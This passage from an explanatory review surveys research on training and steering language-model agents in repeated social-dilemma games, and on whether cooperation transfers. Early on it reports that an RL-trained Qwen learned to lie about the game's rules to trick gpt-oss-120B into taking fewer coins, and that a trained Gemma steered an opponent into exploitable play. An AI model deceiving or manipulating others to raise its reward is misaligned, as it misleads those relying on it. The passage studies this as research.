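An opponent that always defects is easy to resist because it never adapts. Piche and colleagues therefore also used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new copies of Qwen to score as much as possible against one opponent that had stopped learning.

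When the opponent was OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120B, Qwen began to exploit it in Trust-and-Split after about 50 training steps, sometimes by lying about the rules. In one example, gpt-oss-120B has rock and Qwen has scissors, so gpt-oss-120B should get the coins. Qwen claims that scissors beat rock and that it therefore values the coins more, then asks gpt-oss-120B to take fewer. gpt-oss-120B accepts. In one such exchange, gpt-oss-120B's written reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not mention that Qwen might be lying. Qwen also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, though the team trained it against that model only once.

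Training made Qwen more likely to send messages that led to higher scores, and some of those messages were false, though nobody had instructed it to lie. Unlike the broken announcements discussed earlier, the false statement was about the rules, not about what Qwen would do next. The scores don't show whether Qwen internally represented the statement as false. We also don't know how much of its gain came from lying, since a player can also gain against a trusting opponent by asking for more coins.

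Whether lying helped seems to have depended on the opponent. When two models learned together by ordinary training, they reported their hands honestly and then both asked for every coin. A lie gains nothing against a player who asks for everything anyway, but it can work on one that may accept less. Both exploited models date from August 2025 and used a low reasoning setting, so newer models, or the same models with more reasoning, might have noticed the lie.

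A new learner playing against a fixed model trained with Advantage Alignment could not gain by being greedy and learned to cooperate instead. This result held on average over eight runs and is the team's best evidence that the learned strategy works against new opponents.

However, learning to influence an opponent doesn't always lead to cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma to earn as much as possible over five consecutive games, while its opponent learned after each game. The first copy's prompt included a count of all earlier outcomes, which helped it track how the opponent was changing. In the prisoner's dilemma, it steered the opponent into play it could exploit. In the stag hunt, the same method led to better results for both players. The researchers scored each pair on further games against each other, so the scores don't measure play against new opponents.

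### Is it a general habit of reciprocity?

Piche and colleagues tested their trained model against new opponents, but they trained a separate version for each game and report no test of one version on another game. We therefore can't tell whether the version that learned to play like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma would also reciprocate in Trust-and-Split.

The results don't show transfer to new wording either. The team noticed that play could depend on the required answer format, and kept to a format that worked. In their one test of "transfer", they tried to train a different model, Olmo 3 7B, with the same settings. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text.

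### Training on one game and testing on another

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested trained models on new games. They trained Gemma 2 2B on a prisoner's dilemma with moves called action1 and action2, and based some rewards on moral principles. One reward was the two players' total points. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating raises the total by 2 whatever the other player does, so this reward favours constant cooperation. Another reward deducted points for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. Both tit-for-tat and constant cooperation avoid that deduction.

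The model learned moral strategies despite a prompt to get the highest possible score. The researchers report that some of these strategies carried over to several other games. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the new games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a general principle. In similar games, a habit of choosing the cooperative move could look like a moral rule. Even cooperation that carries over may be a poor strategy. The cooperators in Trust-and-Split had also trained on total points, and defectors exploited them heavily.

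*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 paper, describes a harder test, in which researchers trained a model with moral rewards on games presented only as numbers, then measured harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only when the model had trained on repeated public goods games rather than two-player games about reciprocity. This may be because a two-player game can teach a model to copy its partner's last move, which doesn't help in a task without such a partner. If so, the prisoner's dilemma may be a poor game for teaching cooperation more broadly. The drop in harmful actions shows transfer to new settings, but it doesn't show that the model also learned when to retaliate or forgive.

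Other work shows that models can learn to calculate good moves in new games. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trained models on single-round games with two or three moves per player and tested them on games with five to seven. An answer counted as a success if an opponent could gain very little by exploiting it. Success rose from 2% to 61% after training on solved examples, and to 37% on average with a method that didn't need solutions. It was only 7% in games with 12 moves. Prompt length wasn't the main problem, because models still solved 83% of three-move games when the prompts were padded to the same length.

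Training on games can also improve general reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports gains of up to 10.5% on academic tests after models trained by playing zero-sum games against themselves. *MARSHAL* (2025) adds cooperative games and reports better performance when several models work together. Neither result shows whether a strategy such as tit-for-tat carries over to new games or opponents.

A better test would train a separate copy of a model on each of several games and test every copy on all of them. *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) did this with 49 small models and 15 single-round games, giving 210 combinations per model in which the test game differs from the training game. It also shuffled the labels of the moves and tested each model before training. The models learned to choose equilibrium moves, which in a single-round prisoner's dilemma means defecting. The same design could test transfer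 in repeated games if the models trained on reciprocal play and met both cooperators and defectors in every game.

### Lessons from earlier games, or a one-word message

A model can also learn from earlier games through its prompt. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four models played a series of games without further training. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers put at the start of later prompts.

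The final game was a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. The table shows how the models did after different kinds of preparation, with about 30 trials each.

| Games played beforehand | Average points in the final game | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | – |
| A three-round public goods game | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| Two prisoner's dilemmas and a public goods game, in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
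| The same three games, in a planned order | 153.6 | −27.4% |

The smallest drop could be chance, but the two larger ones are less likely to be. The training's effects carried over to a new game, but they made play worse.

The earlier games lasted only three rounds, so cooperation had little time to pay off. The models received lessons about mutual defection and applied them to a longer game with punishment, where cooperation was easier to sustain. In one trial, DeepSeek-V3 cited these lessons and predicted that everyone else would defect, so it defected in the first round. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism". In another response, DeepSeek used a lesson about punishment to justify punishing a player who had contributed 10 tokens when others had contributed 12 to 15.

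These results don't show that practising on easier games always fails. The planned order began with two games that encouraged defection, and the researchers didn't try starting with a coordination game or using lessons written by people.

In a separate experiment, the same four models played a stag hunt. In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0% to 48.3% when each player could send one word. In groups of two pairs from the same model families, cooperation hardly changed (52.2% without messages and 50.0% with them), but average points rose from 17.9 to 30.0.

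Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that simple messages may be more reliable than lessons for coordination problems. But they tested messages only in the stag hunt and lessons only in the public goods game, so they didn't compare the two directly. In a stag hunt, a player who expects the others to cooperate does best by cooperating too, so a one-word message may be enough for them to coordinate. In a public goods game, a player can gain by promising to contribute and then keeping its tokens. The message experiment also had no training stage, so it doesn't show that a learned strategy transfers.

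### Changing play from inside the model

Researchers can also change a model's play without training it or rewording the prompt. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Researchers name a feature after the kind of text that activates it most. Adding a feature's pattern to the model's activity strengthens it, and subtracting the pattern weakens it:

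new activity = old activity + w × the feature's pattern,

where w is positive to strengthen the feature and negative to weaken it.

Chojnacki gave each model all 64 possible histories of a three-round prisoner's dilemma and measured how likely it was to defect in the fourth round. Gemma 2B's average chance of defecting was 69% when he weakened a feature linked to "sacrifice" and 22% when he strengthened it. The same change to a "good faith" feature in Llama 3 8B lowered the average from 75% to 47%. Changing a "trust" feature had little effect, with averages of 50% and 47%.

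The 28-percentage-point drop in defection that the paper attributes to the good-faith feature is the difference between strengthening the feature and weakening it. Llama defected about 70% of the time with the feature unchanged, and strengthening it lowered that rate by about 23 points.

The features' names may also be misleading. Chojnacki tested 2,339 features in Gemma 2B, so some were likely to have both a large effect and a fitting name by chance. One feature linked to the environment had a large effect despite having no obvious connection with the game.

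Chojnacki suggests that the good-faith feature might make models more cooperative outside this game, but he didn't test new games, and the histories came from a fixed list instead of a live opponent. A lower defection rate also isn't necessarily a better strategy. Strengthening the feature could make the model easier to exploit, because the feature changed play in much the same direction for every history, including those where the opponent had always defected.
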